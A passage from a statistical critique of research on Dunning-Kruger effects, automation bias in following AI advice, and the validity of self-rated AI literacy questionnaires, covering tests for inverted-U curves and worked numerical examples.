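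Later work answers some of the other doubts. Ehrlinger and colleagues (2008), a team that included both Dunning and Kruger, found the pattern again, and in one study they offered people incentives to judge themselves accurately. This makes laziness a less likely explanation, though it doesn't address regression. The pattern also appears on real exams. In *Unskilled and unaware* (2024), 653 students estimated their exam scores, and the bottom quarter averaged 46.8 but thought they had got 71.0. Among low performers, greater miscalibration went with greater confidence in their estimates, so they don't seem to have regarded the bad ones as wild guesses.

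Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) offer the most substantial reply. They repeated the logic and grammar studies with thousands of participants rather than dozens. In their model, people rationally estimate their ability by starting with an expectation and adjusting it according to how well each answer seems to have gone. If those impressions are unreliable, people should stay close to their starting expectation, so even low performers who reason sensibly will overestimate themselves. This version of the model produces the Dunning-Kruger pattern even though low and high performers are equally good at judging their own answers.

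Jansen and colleagues found that another version, in which people's ability to tell whether an answer is right depends on their skill, fitted their data better. The 1999 explanation therefore seems partly right, but much of the pattern in the graph would appear without it. The gap between the two lines overstates how much less insight weak performers have. This view also fits the training experiment better than the claim that the whole effect is an artefact.

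### Which objections reach the AI findings

These objections mostly don't apply to the nine-country curve. Horowitz and Kahn compared people's background in AI with how often they changed their answers. Respondents didn't estimate their own scores, so the analysis couldn't subtract scores from estimates and plot the difference against the same scores. The closest measure to self-assessment was the number of practice rounds people got right, which Horowitz and Kahn used as a proxy for self-confidence because respondents had seen their results. Random error in the index of AI background would tend to obscure a curve rather than create one.

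For the same reason, the curve is only analogous to a Dunning-Kruger effect and is not evidence of one. Kruger and Dunning did allow for cautious beginners, because they thought people overestimate themselves only if they know enough to come up with plausible answers. Most people, they noted, realise they can't translate Slovenian proverbs. But they presented this as a limit on their theory and did not predict that reliance on advice would rise and then fall.

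The regression argument also doesn't apply to the link between self-rated AI literacy and overestimation, because Fernandes and colleagues measured literacy with a separate questionnaire. If anything, luck on the logic questions should have lowered the correlation, which was about 0.2.

The better-than-average effect is harder to rule out as an explanation for the link. The calculation above used the same overestimate of 0.5 for everyone, but if some people overrate themselves more than others do on everything, that alone could produce the link.

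Of the three claims, the claim that ChatGPT removes the Dunning-Kruger effect is the most vulnerable to the statistical objection. The model behind it, described earlier, counts a result as a Dunning-Kruger effect if people have a general upward bias and their estimates bunch towards the middle. Fernandes and colleagues cite Burson and colleagues for the theory behind this model. But Burson and colleagues proposed noise plus bias as an alternative to the dual-burden explanation, because it doesn't assume that low performers have a special lack of insight. Fernandes and colleagues model skill separately from the score, which deals with luck on the test but doesn't show whether low performers are unusually bad at judging themselves or the whole group is equally unsure. So even if their result is right, it means that ChatGPT users' estimates follow their underlying skill more closely, not that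 ChatGPT makes unskilled people aware of their lack of skill.

Much of the change also comes from the scores. In the second experiment, ChatGPT users' scores had a standard deviation of 2.44, compared with 3.59 for people working alone. If both sets of scores roughly followed a bell curve, the top and bottom quarters would be 6.2 questions apart with AI and 9.1 without it. The difference in overestimation between those quarters is

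(1 − rise in estimate per extra right answer) × difference in scores

With the rises of 0.44 and 0.29 reported earlier, the difference is about 3.5 questions with AI and 6.5 without. If the rise had stayed at 0.29 and only the scores had moved closer together, the difference would still have fallen to 4.4. About two thirds of the apparent improvement therefore comes from ChatGPT making people's scores more alike, which it could do without teaching them anything about their own performance.

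The old graph even reappears with ranks, which Kruger and Dunning mostly used. Participants in the first ChatGPT experiment also estimated what percentage of the other participants they had outperformed. The actual percentiles below follow from the number of people in each group.

| Score with ChatGPT | People | Actual percentile (average) | Estimated percentile | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or lower | 110 | 22 | 65 | +43 |
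| 14 | 59 | 57 | 71 | +14 |
| 15 | 55 | 80 | 72 | −8 |
| 16 | 22 | 96 | 71 | −25 |

Fernandes and colleagues had reason to focus on estimated scores, since estimated ranks also depend on what people think of everyone else. The estimated ranks alone show a textbook Dunning-Kruger pattern, with the worst performers placing themselves far too high and the best too low. For the reasons the critics give, this does not show that the worst performers had less insight. The four groups' estimates are within seven points of one another, and almost nobody using ChatGPT seems to have known where they stood.

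## Whether the national-security curve really turns down

The regression argument doesn't apply to Horowitz and Kahn's curve, but the fall in switching at high levels of AI background is statistically weak because it depends on few people and on the kind of equation fitted to them. The rise at low levels is fairly secure. Without the fall, the data would still show that some background makes people more willing to take an AI's advice, but not that experts become more careful with it.

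### Where the fitted curve peaks

The squared term in Horowitz and Kahn's equation makes the curve's slope depend on the background index, B. On the log-odds scale,

slope = 1.289 − 2 × 1.547 × B

When B is zero the slope is 1.289, so switching rises. The slope shrinks steadily as B grows, and it reaches zero at

B = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547) = 0.42

Beyond that point, switching falls as the index rises. Most respondents scored well below the peak. The average index was about 0.23, and three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31. The peak is about 1.25 standard deviations above the average, so perhaps a tenth of the sample was on the falling side.

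The next table gives the rates the equation predicts, starting from the reported 20% for people with no AI background.

| AI background index | Position in the sample | Predicted switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI background | 20% |
| 0.20 | Median respondent | 23% |
| 0.31 | Three quarters score lower | 24% |
| 0.42 | Peak of the fitted curve | 25% |
| 0.60 | Well above most respondents | 24% |
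| 0.86 or 0.90 | Highest score anyone reached | 19% |
| 1.00 | Nobody | 16% |

These figures were calculated from the rounded coefficients in the 2023 preprint, so anyone who relies on them should first check them against the published article and its data. The preprint lists the highest observed score as 0.86 in one place and 0.90 in another, but the result is about 19% with either value.

Without the extrapolation to 16%, the fitted curve ends close to where it began. At an index of 0.83, the equation predicts the same switching rate as at zero. Horowitz and Kahn theorize that people at the bottom of the scale are averse to AI and people at the top rely on it appropriately, yet the two groups switch about equally often. Justifying the different descriptions would require evidence about which advice each group accepted.

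The knowledge-quiz curve has a similar problem. Its fall from 25% to 16% ends at a perfect score, but only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions fully correctly. The model's estimate for these people can look precise because the model fits the curve to everyone else's answers and then extends it to them.

The raw averages peak at an index of about 0.2 and mostly fall or level out between there and 0.42, while the fitted curve rises by about one percentage point over the same range. Horowitz and Kahn's statistical adjustments could plausibly explain the difference. For example, women switched more than men, so if men tended to have more AI background, the raw averages would turn down sooner than the adjusted ones.

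But the equation may also have the wrong shape. On the log-odds scale, a curve with a squared term is symmetrical around its peak, so it has to fall as steeply as it rose. If switching rises quickly among beginners and then stays roughly level, this kind of equation cannot describe it.

### Testing the slope at both ends

Both coefficients in Horowitz and Kahn's equation are statistically significant, and the peak is inside the range of the data. These results don't prove an inverted U, though many researchers would accept them as proof. A significant squared term shows only that the relationship bends, and a curve can bend by flattening out without turning down.

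Lind and Mehlum proposed a stricter test in *With or Without U?* (2007; published in the *Oxford Bulletin of Economics and Statistics*, 2010). The slope must be positive at the low end of the data and negative at the high end, and each must be statistically significant on its own. If either slope fails, the data do not establish an inverted U.

Lind and Mehlum illustrate the difference with data on income and inequality from 29 countries. The two coefficients were 2.8 and 2.9 standard errors from zero, but the slope at the richest end was only 1.85 standard errors below zero. The inverted U was still significant at the 5% level, but by a much smaller margin than the two coefficients were.

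The published table is enough to run half of this test on the aircraft data. At an index of zero, the slope is the first coefficient, 1.289. Its standard error is 0.483, so the slope is 2.7 standard errors above zero and easily passes the test for a rise.

At the top of the observed range, 0.86, the slope is 1.289 − 2 × 1.547 × 0.86 = −1.37. To find its standard error, a researcher also needs to know how the errors in the two coefficients are correlated. With r for that correlation,

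(standard error of slope)² = 0.483² + (2B × 0.653)² + 2r × 0.483 × (2B × 0.653)

where 0.653 is the standard error of the squared term's coefficient. The preprint does not report r. The fall passes at the 5% level only if r is below about −0.7.

The correlation r between the errors in the two coefficients is probably negative. The index and its square rise together, so a regression can fit the data almost as well with a larger positive first coefficient and a larger negative second one. For a skewed variable with the same average and spread as the index, r is about −0.9. The slope at 0.86 would then be 1.9 standard errors below zero, with a p-value of about 0.03, meaning that a downward slope at least this steep would appear about 3% of the time if there were no downturn and the equation had the right shape.

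This result depends on the upper limit of the range tested. Lind and Mehlum suggest that researchers can choose a narrower range to make sure the turn isn't just a marginal feature of the data. If the range ends at an index of 0.60, which probably only a few per cent of respondents exceeded, the test does not confirm a downturn. With r at −0.9, the slope there is only about 1.4 standard errors below zero. The downturn becomes statistically clear only at about 0.7, more than three standard deviations above the average.

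In their review of applied work, Lind and Mehlum thought that most researchers who claimed to have found a U shape had reasonably good grounds, provided that the turning point was not too close to the end of the data. The aircraft curve meets this condition if closeness means distance along the scale, since its peak, at 0.42, is near the middle of the observed range. The case for it looks weaker if closeness means the number of people beyond the peak.

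### How a squared term can create a false downturn

Passing Lind and Mehlum's test would still not show that the curve turns down, because the test assumes that the equation has the right shape. *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) objects to the test for this reason. It gives the example of a logarithmic curve, which rises more and more slowly but never falls. Under realistic conditions, a regression with a squared term could wrongly identify such a curve as U-shaped in 100% of simulations, even with the stricter test that checks the slope at both ends.

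A small invented example shows how this happens. Suppose people switch 20% of the time at an index of 0, 24% at 0.2 and 25% at 0.4. Switching rises and begins to level off, but it never falls. Only one curve with a squared term passes through all three points, and it predicts, purely because of the equation's shape, that switching will fall to 18% at an index of 0.8.

A researcher with some data at 0.8 would be less likely to get the wrong shape, but only if those data carried enough weight. A regression minimizes the total error across all observations, so if most people are at the low end, fitting the steep rise there reduces the error more than missing a few people at the top increases it. A larger sample with the same distribution doesn't help, because it only makes the wrong shape more statistically significant.

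In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) found this problem in a study of AI and creativity. The study asked 188 workers how much they used AI and had their supervisors rate their creativity. A regression with a squared term suggested that moderate users were the most creative. But 38% of the workers scored between 1 and 2 on the seven-point scale of AI use, and fewer than 10% scored between 6 and 7. When Simonsohn removed the workers at the bottom but kept the heavy users, the downturn at the top disappeared. He also created artificial creativity scores that always rose with AI use. When he made the rise at the bottom steep enough, the regression again produced a downturn at the top.

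The aircraft data have a similar imbalance. Three quarters of respondents scored in just over the bottom third of the index's observed range, where switching rose. But the aircraft experiment was far larger. The regression's 26,214 trials come from nearly 6,000 people, so several hundred people probably scored beyond the fitted peak, which should be enough to examine their switching directly.

Simonsohn's alternative, published in 2018 as *Two Lines*, does this by fitting one straight line to people with low scores and another to people with high scores. The test finds an inverted U only if the first line slopes up and the second slopes down, both significantly. The relationship doesn't have to be straight within either group, because each line only estimates that group's average slope. The lines also don't have to meet, because forcing them to would again let the steep part of the data affect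 the line fitted to the other part.

The result can depend on where the first line stops and the second begins. In Simonsohn's simulations, splitting the data at the peak of the squared equation was the worst of the methods he compared for detecting real U shapes, even though it seems a natural choice. His preferred procedure, which he calls "Robin Hood", starts from a flexible curve and then moves the dividing point to strengthen whichever line has the weaker evidence.

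This test requires each respondent's index and decisions, so nobody can run it on the published table. Each person made several decisions, so the analysis would also have to account for similarity among the same person's decisions. In *Post-publication review succeeds again! (Two-lines edition.)* (2017), the statistician Andrew Gelman describes how Yair Heller found problems with the original version of the test and Simonsohn fixed them. By Simonsohn's account, the test gave false positives about 20% of the time in Heller's example, where the data were noisier in one part of the range than in the other. Standard errors that allow for unequal noise solved this.

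Gelman doubts that a yes-or-no significance test suits such questions. His objection is reasonable here, because an army deciding how much to teach its soldiers needs to know how large the fall is and how uncertain the estimate is. A flexible curve with an uncertainty band would show both. Simonsohn agrees that flexible curves are better for displaying data, but he argues that they require arbitrary choices about smoothing, and that one choice may show a U shape while another does not. The aircraft data could support both kinds of analysis.

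Until someone does this, the best evidence for a downturn is the plot of raw averages, because it doesn't use a squared term. In that plot, switching falls somewhat after its early peak and then levels out. Horowitz and Kahn describe the fall without testing whether it could be due to chance. The plot fits the phrase "leveling off" in their abstract better than it fits a steady decline to 16%.

### Switching more without following more bad advice

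Even if the downturn in switching were proven, it would not show that automation bias falls too, because the switching rate includes both useful corrections and new mistakes. The invented figures below show two ways to produce nearly the switching curve that Horowitz and Kahn report. They assume that half the advice is right and half is wrong.

| | Low background | Middling background | High background |
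|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall switching in both cases** | 20% | 25% | 19% |
| First case: after right advice | 20% | 32% | 24% |
| First case: after wrong advice | 20% | 18% | 14% |
| Second case: after right advice | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| Second case: after wrong advice | 20% | 30% | 10% |

In the first case, people follow less wrong advice at each higher level of background, so even a little learning helps. In the second, a little learning makes people follow much more wrong advice, and a lot of learning removes that effect. Overall switching is the same in both cases, so the published curve cannot show which is closer to the truth.

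Some switches may not have been responses to the advice. Respondents could answer only "friendly" or "enemy", so anyone who changed their first answer when the AI agreed with it moved away from the advice. The main outcome still counts this as switching. People who answer carelessly could therefore look more reliant on the AI than they are.

The switching rate can reasonably be defended as a measure of automation bias. The AI was right only half the time, so its advice was worthless and any general tendency to follow it was more reliance than its accuracy warranted. But the same argument undermines the theory's other claim, that people with no AI background are too averse to AI advice, because they could hardly be too averse to worthless advice. The argument also relies on a fact respondents had no way of knowing. Many of them had read that the AI was extensively tested, and someone unsure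 about a half-hidden aircraft might sensibly have deferred to it.

### The accuracy of people's switches

Horowitz and Kahn's appendix result comes closer to measuring appropriate reliance. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Combining this percentage with the switching curve gives a rough estimate of how often people followed wrong advice. The estimate assumes that the same percentages apply to all respondents, that they rise steadily with background, and that every switch followed the advice.

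| | No background | Fitted peak | Highest observed background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, share of all trials | 20% | 25% | 19% |
| Share of switches that helped | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Helpful switches, share of all trials | 10% | 15% | 13% |
| Harmful switches, share of all trials | 10% | 10% | 6% |

On these assumptions, the extra switches made by people with middling background are all useful corrections. They follow no more wrong advice than people with no background, and the best-informed people follow less. As background increases, automation bias would then stay flat at first and fall later, without an inverted U. The assumptions are too crude to establish this, but Horowitz and Kahn's own appendix may fit the case for teaching people about AI better than the case against teaching them a little.

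The appendix result leaves out cases where people kept their first answer, so it doesn't measure how much good advice they rejected. Someone who switched only once in the experiment, and happened to be right, would count as 100% accurate even after rejecting several useful corrections. The percentage also depends on people's first answers, because those who start with more wrong answers have more chances to make helpful switches, even if they follow every recommendation without thinking.

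It is also unclear why knowledge of AI should have helped. Participants could not tell from a recommendation whether it was right, so their only useful evidence was the aircraft itself. Knowing that AI makes mistakes might prompt someone to think again about the shape of a wing, but they would still need to know what shape to expect. People with more AI background may have paid more attention or been better at the task. Comparing only people with low practice scores does not rule this out, because five practice questions measure skill poorly.

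### What would establish an inverted U in automation bias

The experiment recorded the first answer, whether the advice was right and the final answer, which are the data a better analysis needs. Respondents received AI advice in 39,903 trials, and the advice was wrong in about half of them, or 20,000. If first answers were right about half the time, respondents with a right first answer received wrong advice in roughly 10,000 trials.

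An inverted U in automation bias would mean that people in those trials gave up right answers more often as their AI background rose from none to moderate, and then less often as it rose further. Both changes would have to be larger than chance would explain in an analysis that doesn't assume a downturn, such as the two-lines test. The easier rounds would be the best evidence, because respondents could see enough of the aircraft to have a reason to reject the advice. The West Point study used such rounds but did not test for a curve.

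A similar analysis of people who started with a wrong answer and received correct advice would show whether those with the most background were also better at using AI. They would be more discerning if they gave up fewer right answers but accepted as many useful corrections as everyone else. If they also accepted fewer corrections, they might just be harder to persuade, with less automation bias but more algorithm aversion.

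## Whether the questionnaires measure knowledge of AI

Both findings depend on questionnaires in which people mostly rate themselves. In recent studies that used both self-ratings and tests, the two barely agreed.

### What the AI background index counts

Kahn and colleagues print the questions behind Horowitz and Kahn's index and explain how they changed its weights for the West Point study.

| Part of the index | What respondents reported or answered | Weight in the 2023 preprint | Weight in the West Point study |
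|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Two quiz questions about AI | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Familiarity | Hearing about AI, following AI news, studying it or working with it | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| Experience | Programming, and using everyday applications they recognised as AI (plus degree subject at West Point) | 2/5 | 1/3 |

The first quiz question asked which of three statements about AI were correct. The second asked what types of AI there are, and the intended answer was presumably "Supervised, Unsupervised and Reinforcement Learning". These are types of machine learning, which is only one branch of AI, so an expert could reasonably have chosen "None of the above".

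Horowitz and Kahn gave the quiz the smallest weight because it was so hard. Only 25 of the 9,016 people got a perfect score, while random guessing would produce about 225. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the three statements, then picked at random from the second question's five answers other than "I don't know", would get both questions right one time in 40. Many people presumably chose "I don't know" or ticked too few statements, so a perfect score depended partly on how they used the tick boxes.

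The weights also produce odd scores. If the index is a simple weighted sum, someone with a perfect quiz score but no reported familiarity or experience gets 0.2, just below the average of 0.23. Someone who answers no quiz question correctly but has full marks on the other two parts gets 0.8, close to the highest score anyone reached.

High scorers on the other two parts may not be experts either. The experience questions listed nine applications, including online translators, film recommendations and search engines, and asked whether respondents had used each one and whether it used AI. All nine plausibly use AI, so people who said yes every time would score as well as people who knew the answers.

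The highest level of familiarity respondents could choose was "extensive experience in AI research and/or development". Nobody checked whether those who chose it had this experience, and false answers distort a group most when few people belong in it. For example, if 1% of 9,000 respondents had such experience and 2% of the rest chose this level carelessly or to impress, the group would contain 90 people with the experience and about 178 without it.

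A more basic problem is that no question covered how or when AI goes wrong. The theory depends on experts knowing when to check a system's output. A web developer who follows AI news and uses a translation app could score highly without knowing when to check. If switching does fall at the top of the index, the reason could be another trait that high scorers share.

Kahn and colleagues adopted equal weights because the cadets found the quiz easier. Of the 236 cadets, 33 (14%) got both questions right. The new question about degrees may have had no effect on the experience score. In both samples, the average experience score is three quarters of the average of the programming and application scores, and nobody scored above 0.75. This would happen if the degree counted for a quarter of the experience score and nobody got credit for it, perhaps because the scoring required an advanced degree.

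### Familiarity before and after ChatGPT

One of the nine applications was "a chatbot that offers advice or customer support". Someone who said yes in 2022, before most people had used ChatGPT, had probably dealt with an automated assistant on a bank's or shop's website. The cadets answered the same question in May 2025, when someone who said yes might be using a language model every day.

Daily users have many chances to see a chatbot make mistakes, and the theory attributes that kind of experience to experts. They may also see so many useful answers that they stop checking. Either way, someone who scored 0.4 in 2025 may be a different kind of user from someone who scored 0.4 in 2022, so placing the cadets on the 2022 curve is risky even if the questions are identical. The bottom of the scale has probably changed too, because people who have never heard of AI are much rarer now.

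### What SNAIL asks

SNAIL, the self-rating from the ChatGPT experiments, began with a Delphi study, in which experts judge proposals over several rounds. In *Delphi study for the development and preliminary validation of an item set*, Laupichler, Aster and Raupach (2023) report that the experts judged 38 of 47 possible items relevant. The items are claims about oneself. Mount Sinai's library lists, among others, "I can tell if the technologies I use are supported by artificial intelligence" and "I can explain why artificial intelligence has recently become increasingly important".

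Laupichler, Aster and colleagues then gave the items to people with no formal education in AI or computer science (*Development of the "Scale for the assessment of non-experts' AI literacy"*, 2023). They identified the three parts of the scale using factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people tend to answer alike. They removed items that overlapped too much with others or had too little in common with them, leaving 31.

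This work shows that the items cover relevant topics and form coherent groups, but not that people's answers are true. Someone who exaggerates every technical skill by the same amount still answers consistently, so factor analysis cannot distinguish that person from someone who has the skills.

In the first ChatGPT experiment, participants rated their technical understanding at 3.83 on average, compared with 5.03 for critical appraisal and 5.02 for practical application. The 377 students in *Medical students' AI literacy and attitudes towards AI* also rated their technical understanding lowest, at 2.85 in one medical school and 2.50 in the other. A "high" rating for technical understanding is therefore high only relative to other participants' ratings. In the ChatGPT experiment, someone one standard deviation above average rated their technical understanding at about 5.4, only slightly higher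 than the average rating for critical appraisal.

### Generous self-raters

The correlation of about 0.2 between technical understanding and overestimation may simply reflect how generously people rate themselves in general.

Style would not need to be very powerful to produce this link. If it is the only thing that connects the two measures, then

correlation between them = (correlation of literacy rating with style) × (correlation of overestimation with style)

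If response style correlated at 0.45 with each of two measures, it would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.20 between them (0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20). Response style would then account for about a fifth of the variance in each measure.

The results partly fit this explanation. A general habit of rating generously would explain why higher ratings on every part of SNAIL went with higher estimates, and why scores on the parts are correlated with each other (0.81 between critical appraisal and practical application). But this habit should also raise people's confidence in each answer, and in the first experiment technical understanding had the weakest link with average confidence (0.13, compared with 0.25 and 0.24 for the other two parts). These differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to think that technical understanding measures the habit especially well.

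The order of the questions may have strengthened the link. As in *Explaining Too Much?*, participants rated themselves after estimating their scores, so a good impression of the session may have raised both the ratings and the estimates. The aircraft surveys also asked about AI after the task. Accepting or rejecting an AI's advice is unlikely to change what people then say about their programming experience, but it could affect how much they say they trust AI. Asking about AI before the task might instead prompt people to treat the advice differently. Asking in a separate session some weeks earlier would avoid both problems.

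Fernandes and colleagues could not compare the two groups to separate self-rating style from faith in AI, because the group without AI did not fill in the SNAIL questionnaire. Even if it had, with 245 people in one group and 207 in the other, the study would have had only slightly better than an even chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.2 in the first group from zero in the second.

The existing data allow a partial check, because ChatGPT users also estimated how many questions they would have answered correctly without AI (11.6 on average in the first experiment). If people with high technical ratings gave higher estimates for their unaided scores too, that would favour the style explanation, whereas higher estimates only for their work with ChatGPT would make faith in AI more likely. Neither result would be conclusive, because nobody measured these people's unaided performance.

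### Self-ratings compared with tests

Whether a questionnaire tests knowledge or asks for self-ratings would matter less if self-ratings closely matched knowledge. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies in which German-speaking adults took both a test of AI literacy and a self-rating questionnaire called MAILS. The table also includes *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which studied teachers in Taiwan, and *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026), a small study of students.

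| Sample | People | Correlation of self-rating with test |
|---|---|---|
| German-speaking adults, earliest study | 120 | 0.21 |
| German-speaking adults, 51-question test | 514 | 0.04 |
| German-speaking adults, 12-question test | 2,131 | 0.05 |
| Taiwanese teachers | 288 | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| Students | about 12 | −0.39 |

The figures for teachers are a range because Zhang and colleagues compared four parts of a self-rating with three parts of a test. The number of students can be calculated from the reported correlation and p-value, and we can learn almost nothing from such a small group.

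Verí's combined estimate of the correlation between self-ratings and test scores in the three German-language studies is 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.16. If both measures follow bell curves, this means that someone in the top half of the self-ratings has about a 52% chance of being in the top half of the test scores, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The largest study reports a p-value that doesn't match its full sample, so its weight in this estimate is uncertain, but leaving it out raises the combined correlation only to 0.11.

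Poor tests are unlikely to explain the weak correlation between test scores and people's opinions of themselves. Scores on the 51-question and 12-question tests correlated much more strongly with scores on another test of AI knowledge (0.58 and 0.59, respectively).

None of these studies used SNAIL. It might do better, since MAILS also covers confidence and self-management, and one research programme produced all three German-language results. But SNAIL has the same weakness, as *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which introduced the 51-question test, lists it among the scales that record only how people perceive their own knowledge.

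Zhang and colleagues also looked for groups of teachers with similar combinations of self-ratings and scores. They found a group that overestimated itself only among teachers who had previously studied AI literacy, 75 of 186 people. This seems to support the fear that a little teaching inflates confidence more than knowledge, but the contrast with the other teachers depends partly on which gaps Zhang and colleagues counted as overestimation. The 75 rated themselves only slightly above average and scored near or below it. Among teachers who had not studied AI literacy, 33 of 102 gave themselves roughly average ratings and scored slightly below average, which Zhang and colleagues called a modest gap rather than overestimation.

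The distinction between ratings and knowledge also matters when SNAIL is used to evaluate courses, as its developers intended. *Are they lit?*, a dissertation on the scale, describes a version in which students rate both their current literacy and, looking back, their literacy before the course. Students may not know at the start how much there is to learn, so this version lets them apply the same standard to both ratings. But students who expect a course to have helped can also make themselves seem to have improved by lowering their "before" rating.

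### Tested knowledge and the use of AI

Tested knowledge seems to be a better predictor of how well people work with AI than self-rated knowledge. Verí describes a study of 83 people who took GLAT, a 20-question test on generative AI, and also rated their own skill with ChatGPT. Their test scores were better than their self-ratings at predicting their performance on tasks with AI. Once the analysis accounted for test scores and other differences, higher self-ratings went with slightly worse performance, though this could have been chance.

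People who do better on tests of AI knowledge may also be more cautious. In a study of 800 adults in Israel, summarised by Verí, people trusted generative AI less if they knew more about its place in society or about how to judge the knowledge it produces.

Self-reports can predict behaviour if they contain questions relevant to that behaviour. One 13-item questionnaire covers habits such as verifying an AI's answers. According to Verí, people with higher scores judged the truth of claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based assistant. Checking answers is closer to appropriate reliance than explaining why AI has become important, so a questionnaire about habits might suit research on automation bias better than one about understanding.

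None of these studies tested people's AI literacy and then recorded how often they followed wrong advice. The aircraft experiment comes closest, but its quiz had only two questions, and the published curve for the quiz shows all switching, not just switches to wrong advice.

### Checking self-ratings with invented terms

Psychologists can measure self-rating style by asking people which terms they know from a list that includes some made-up ones. Claiming to know a made-up term is called overclaiming. For AI, the list might mix real terms such as "overfitting" and "reinforcement learning" with made-up ones such as "lateral gradient folding". The example below uses 15 real terms and five made-up ones.

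| | Real terms claimed | Invented terms claimed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 12 of 15 (80%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 80 points |
| Second person | 12 of 15 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0 points |

These two people would appear equally knowledgeable on an ordinary self-rating. The difference between the percentages roughly measures knowledge, and the share of invented terms a person claims to know roughly measures how generously they rate themselves. Researchers could repeat the ChatGPT experiment and check whether self-rated technical understanding still predicts overestimation among people who overclaim equally. If it doesn't, generous self-rating probably explains the link.

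Questionnaires that use invented terms to detect boasting can also count honest errors as boasting. A knowledgeable person may recognise the parts of an invented term and assume they have read about it. AI researchers also coin terms so quickly that a term invented for a questionnaire may soon come into real use.

The aircraft survey already contains a crude version of this check. The options for its second quiz question included lists with dubious types of AI, such as "Monitored" and "Signal Learning", as well as "I don't know". People who chose a wrong list instead of "I don't know" claimed knowledge they lacked. Comparing how often people gave each answer at different levels of familiarity and experience would show whether those with a middling background are especially prone to such claims. Horowitz and Kahn's theory assumes that these people overrate their understanding of AI, but the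 index does not measure whether they do.

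## Whether overestimating one's results leads to following wrong advice

Fernandes and colleagues write that the bias behind overestimating one's results leads users to "over-rely on AI systems". But their experiments measured overestimation, not how often people followed an AI's wrong advice, and other research suggests that one kind of overconfidence makes people take less advice.

People can overestimate their score because they think they are good at the task without help, or because they think they and the AI did well together. Suppose an analyst tries to identify ten aircraft with an AI's help, gets six right and thinks she got nine. If she thinks so because she trusts her own judgment, she will tend to overrule the AI when it disagrees with her. If she thinks so because she assumes the AI caught her mistakes, she has little reason to check its answers. She overestimates by three in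 both cases, but only her trust in the AI makes automation bias more likely.

Participants in the first ChatGPT experiment seem to have held both beliefs. They thought they would have got 11.61 questions right without AI, whereas the people who took the test unaided for Jansen and colleagues averaged 9.45. They also thought ChatGPT had added 4.89 questions to their score, when the same comparison suggests it added 3.53. Their overestimation can therefore be split in two:

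estimate − score = (overrating of own ability) + (overrating of the AI's help)

16.50 − 12.98 = (11.61 − 9.45) + (4.89 − 3.53) = 2.16 + 1.36

On these figures, about 60% of the overestimation came from people's inflated view of their own ability. This estimate is rough because it compares two samples and relies on people's guesses about how they would have done alone.

People who overestimate themselves may still follow an AI's advice if they rate the AI even higher. These participants had good reason to defer to ChatGPT, because they thought it would have got 17.7 right by itself, about six more than they would have got alone.

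### People who trust their own ability take less advice

In the nine-country experiment, people who got none of the five practice rounds right later switched their answers on AI advice more than 25% of the time, while those who got all five right did so 18% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as an effect of self-confidence. The high scorers also paid more attention to how the AI was described, switching about 20% of the time when it was described as well tested and 16% when it was described as still in testing. Low scorers switched at about the same rate for both descriptions.

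Horowitz and Kahn inferred this confidence from the practice scores instead of asking about it. A high score could also reflect real skill, and a skilled person is right to keep a good answer. But with only five hard rounds, luck probably explains most of the differences in scores. Many people with perfect scores had probably guessed well and then concluded from the feedback that they were good at the task. Their lower switching rate looks like an effect of undeserved confidence, although a few skilled people, or careless people with the lowest scores, could account for part of the difference.

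An older study, *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), supports the same conclusion. It examined how people's confidence in AI and in themselves affects whether they accept an AI's suggestions. In Horowitz and Kahn's summary, self-confidence was the main influence in every group tested. People with low self-confidence were more willing to rely on the AI, while those with high self-confidence sometimes rejected its input unfairly. Chong and colleagues also describe a vicious cycle in which people blame themselves for mistakes that came from a poor AI, lose confidence and then rely on the AI even more, so that they follow wrong advice because they underestimate themselves.

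A more recent study found the same relation with a chatbot. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 Americans to plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Before each one, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in AI. They could then ask to see a plan written by GPT-4, which they did 81% of the time. An increase of one standard deviation in self-confidence was associated with about 80% lower odds of asking, while the same increase in confidence in the AI was associated with odds about five times as high. Among those who asked, the more self-confident also copied slightly less of the plan.

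None of these studies shows that self-confidence improves judgment, since people who switch less may also miss useful corrections.

### Rejecting good advice can make people overestimate their scores

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), the best-known study of overestimation and reliance, seems to support the same conclusion. In it, 249 people answered logic questions with four options each, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right on four of every six questions. After each set of six, participants estimated how many they had got right. Those who overestimated their scores relied less on the AI than others did, and so missed corrections that would have helped them.

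However, participants estimated their scores for their final answers, which they gave after seeing the advice. The estimates therefore reflect both what participants thought of their own ability and what they thought of the AI's help. There is also a statistical problem, because taking or rejecting advice changes the actual score, which is one of the two numbers used to calculate overestimation.

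In an invented example, two people would each get two of six questions right without AI. One always takes the AI's advice and the other always ignores it. Both think they got four right in the end.

| | Final score | Estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right on 4 of 6, advice followed | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| AI right on 4 of 6, advice ignored | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| AI right on 1 of 6, advice followed | 1 | 4 | 3 |
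| AI right on 1 of 6, advice ignored | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The person who ignores advice overestimates more than the person who follows it when they use the better AI, and less when they use the worse one. Both hold the same beliefs about their scores, so a link between overestimation and reliance can arise, or change direction, just because the AI is better or worse than its users. He et al. used an AI that was right two thirds of the time on hard questions, which probably put it ahead of many participants. Some participants may therefore have overestimated their scores because they had rejected good advice, rather than rejecting the advice because they overestimated themselves.

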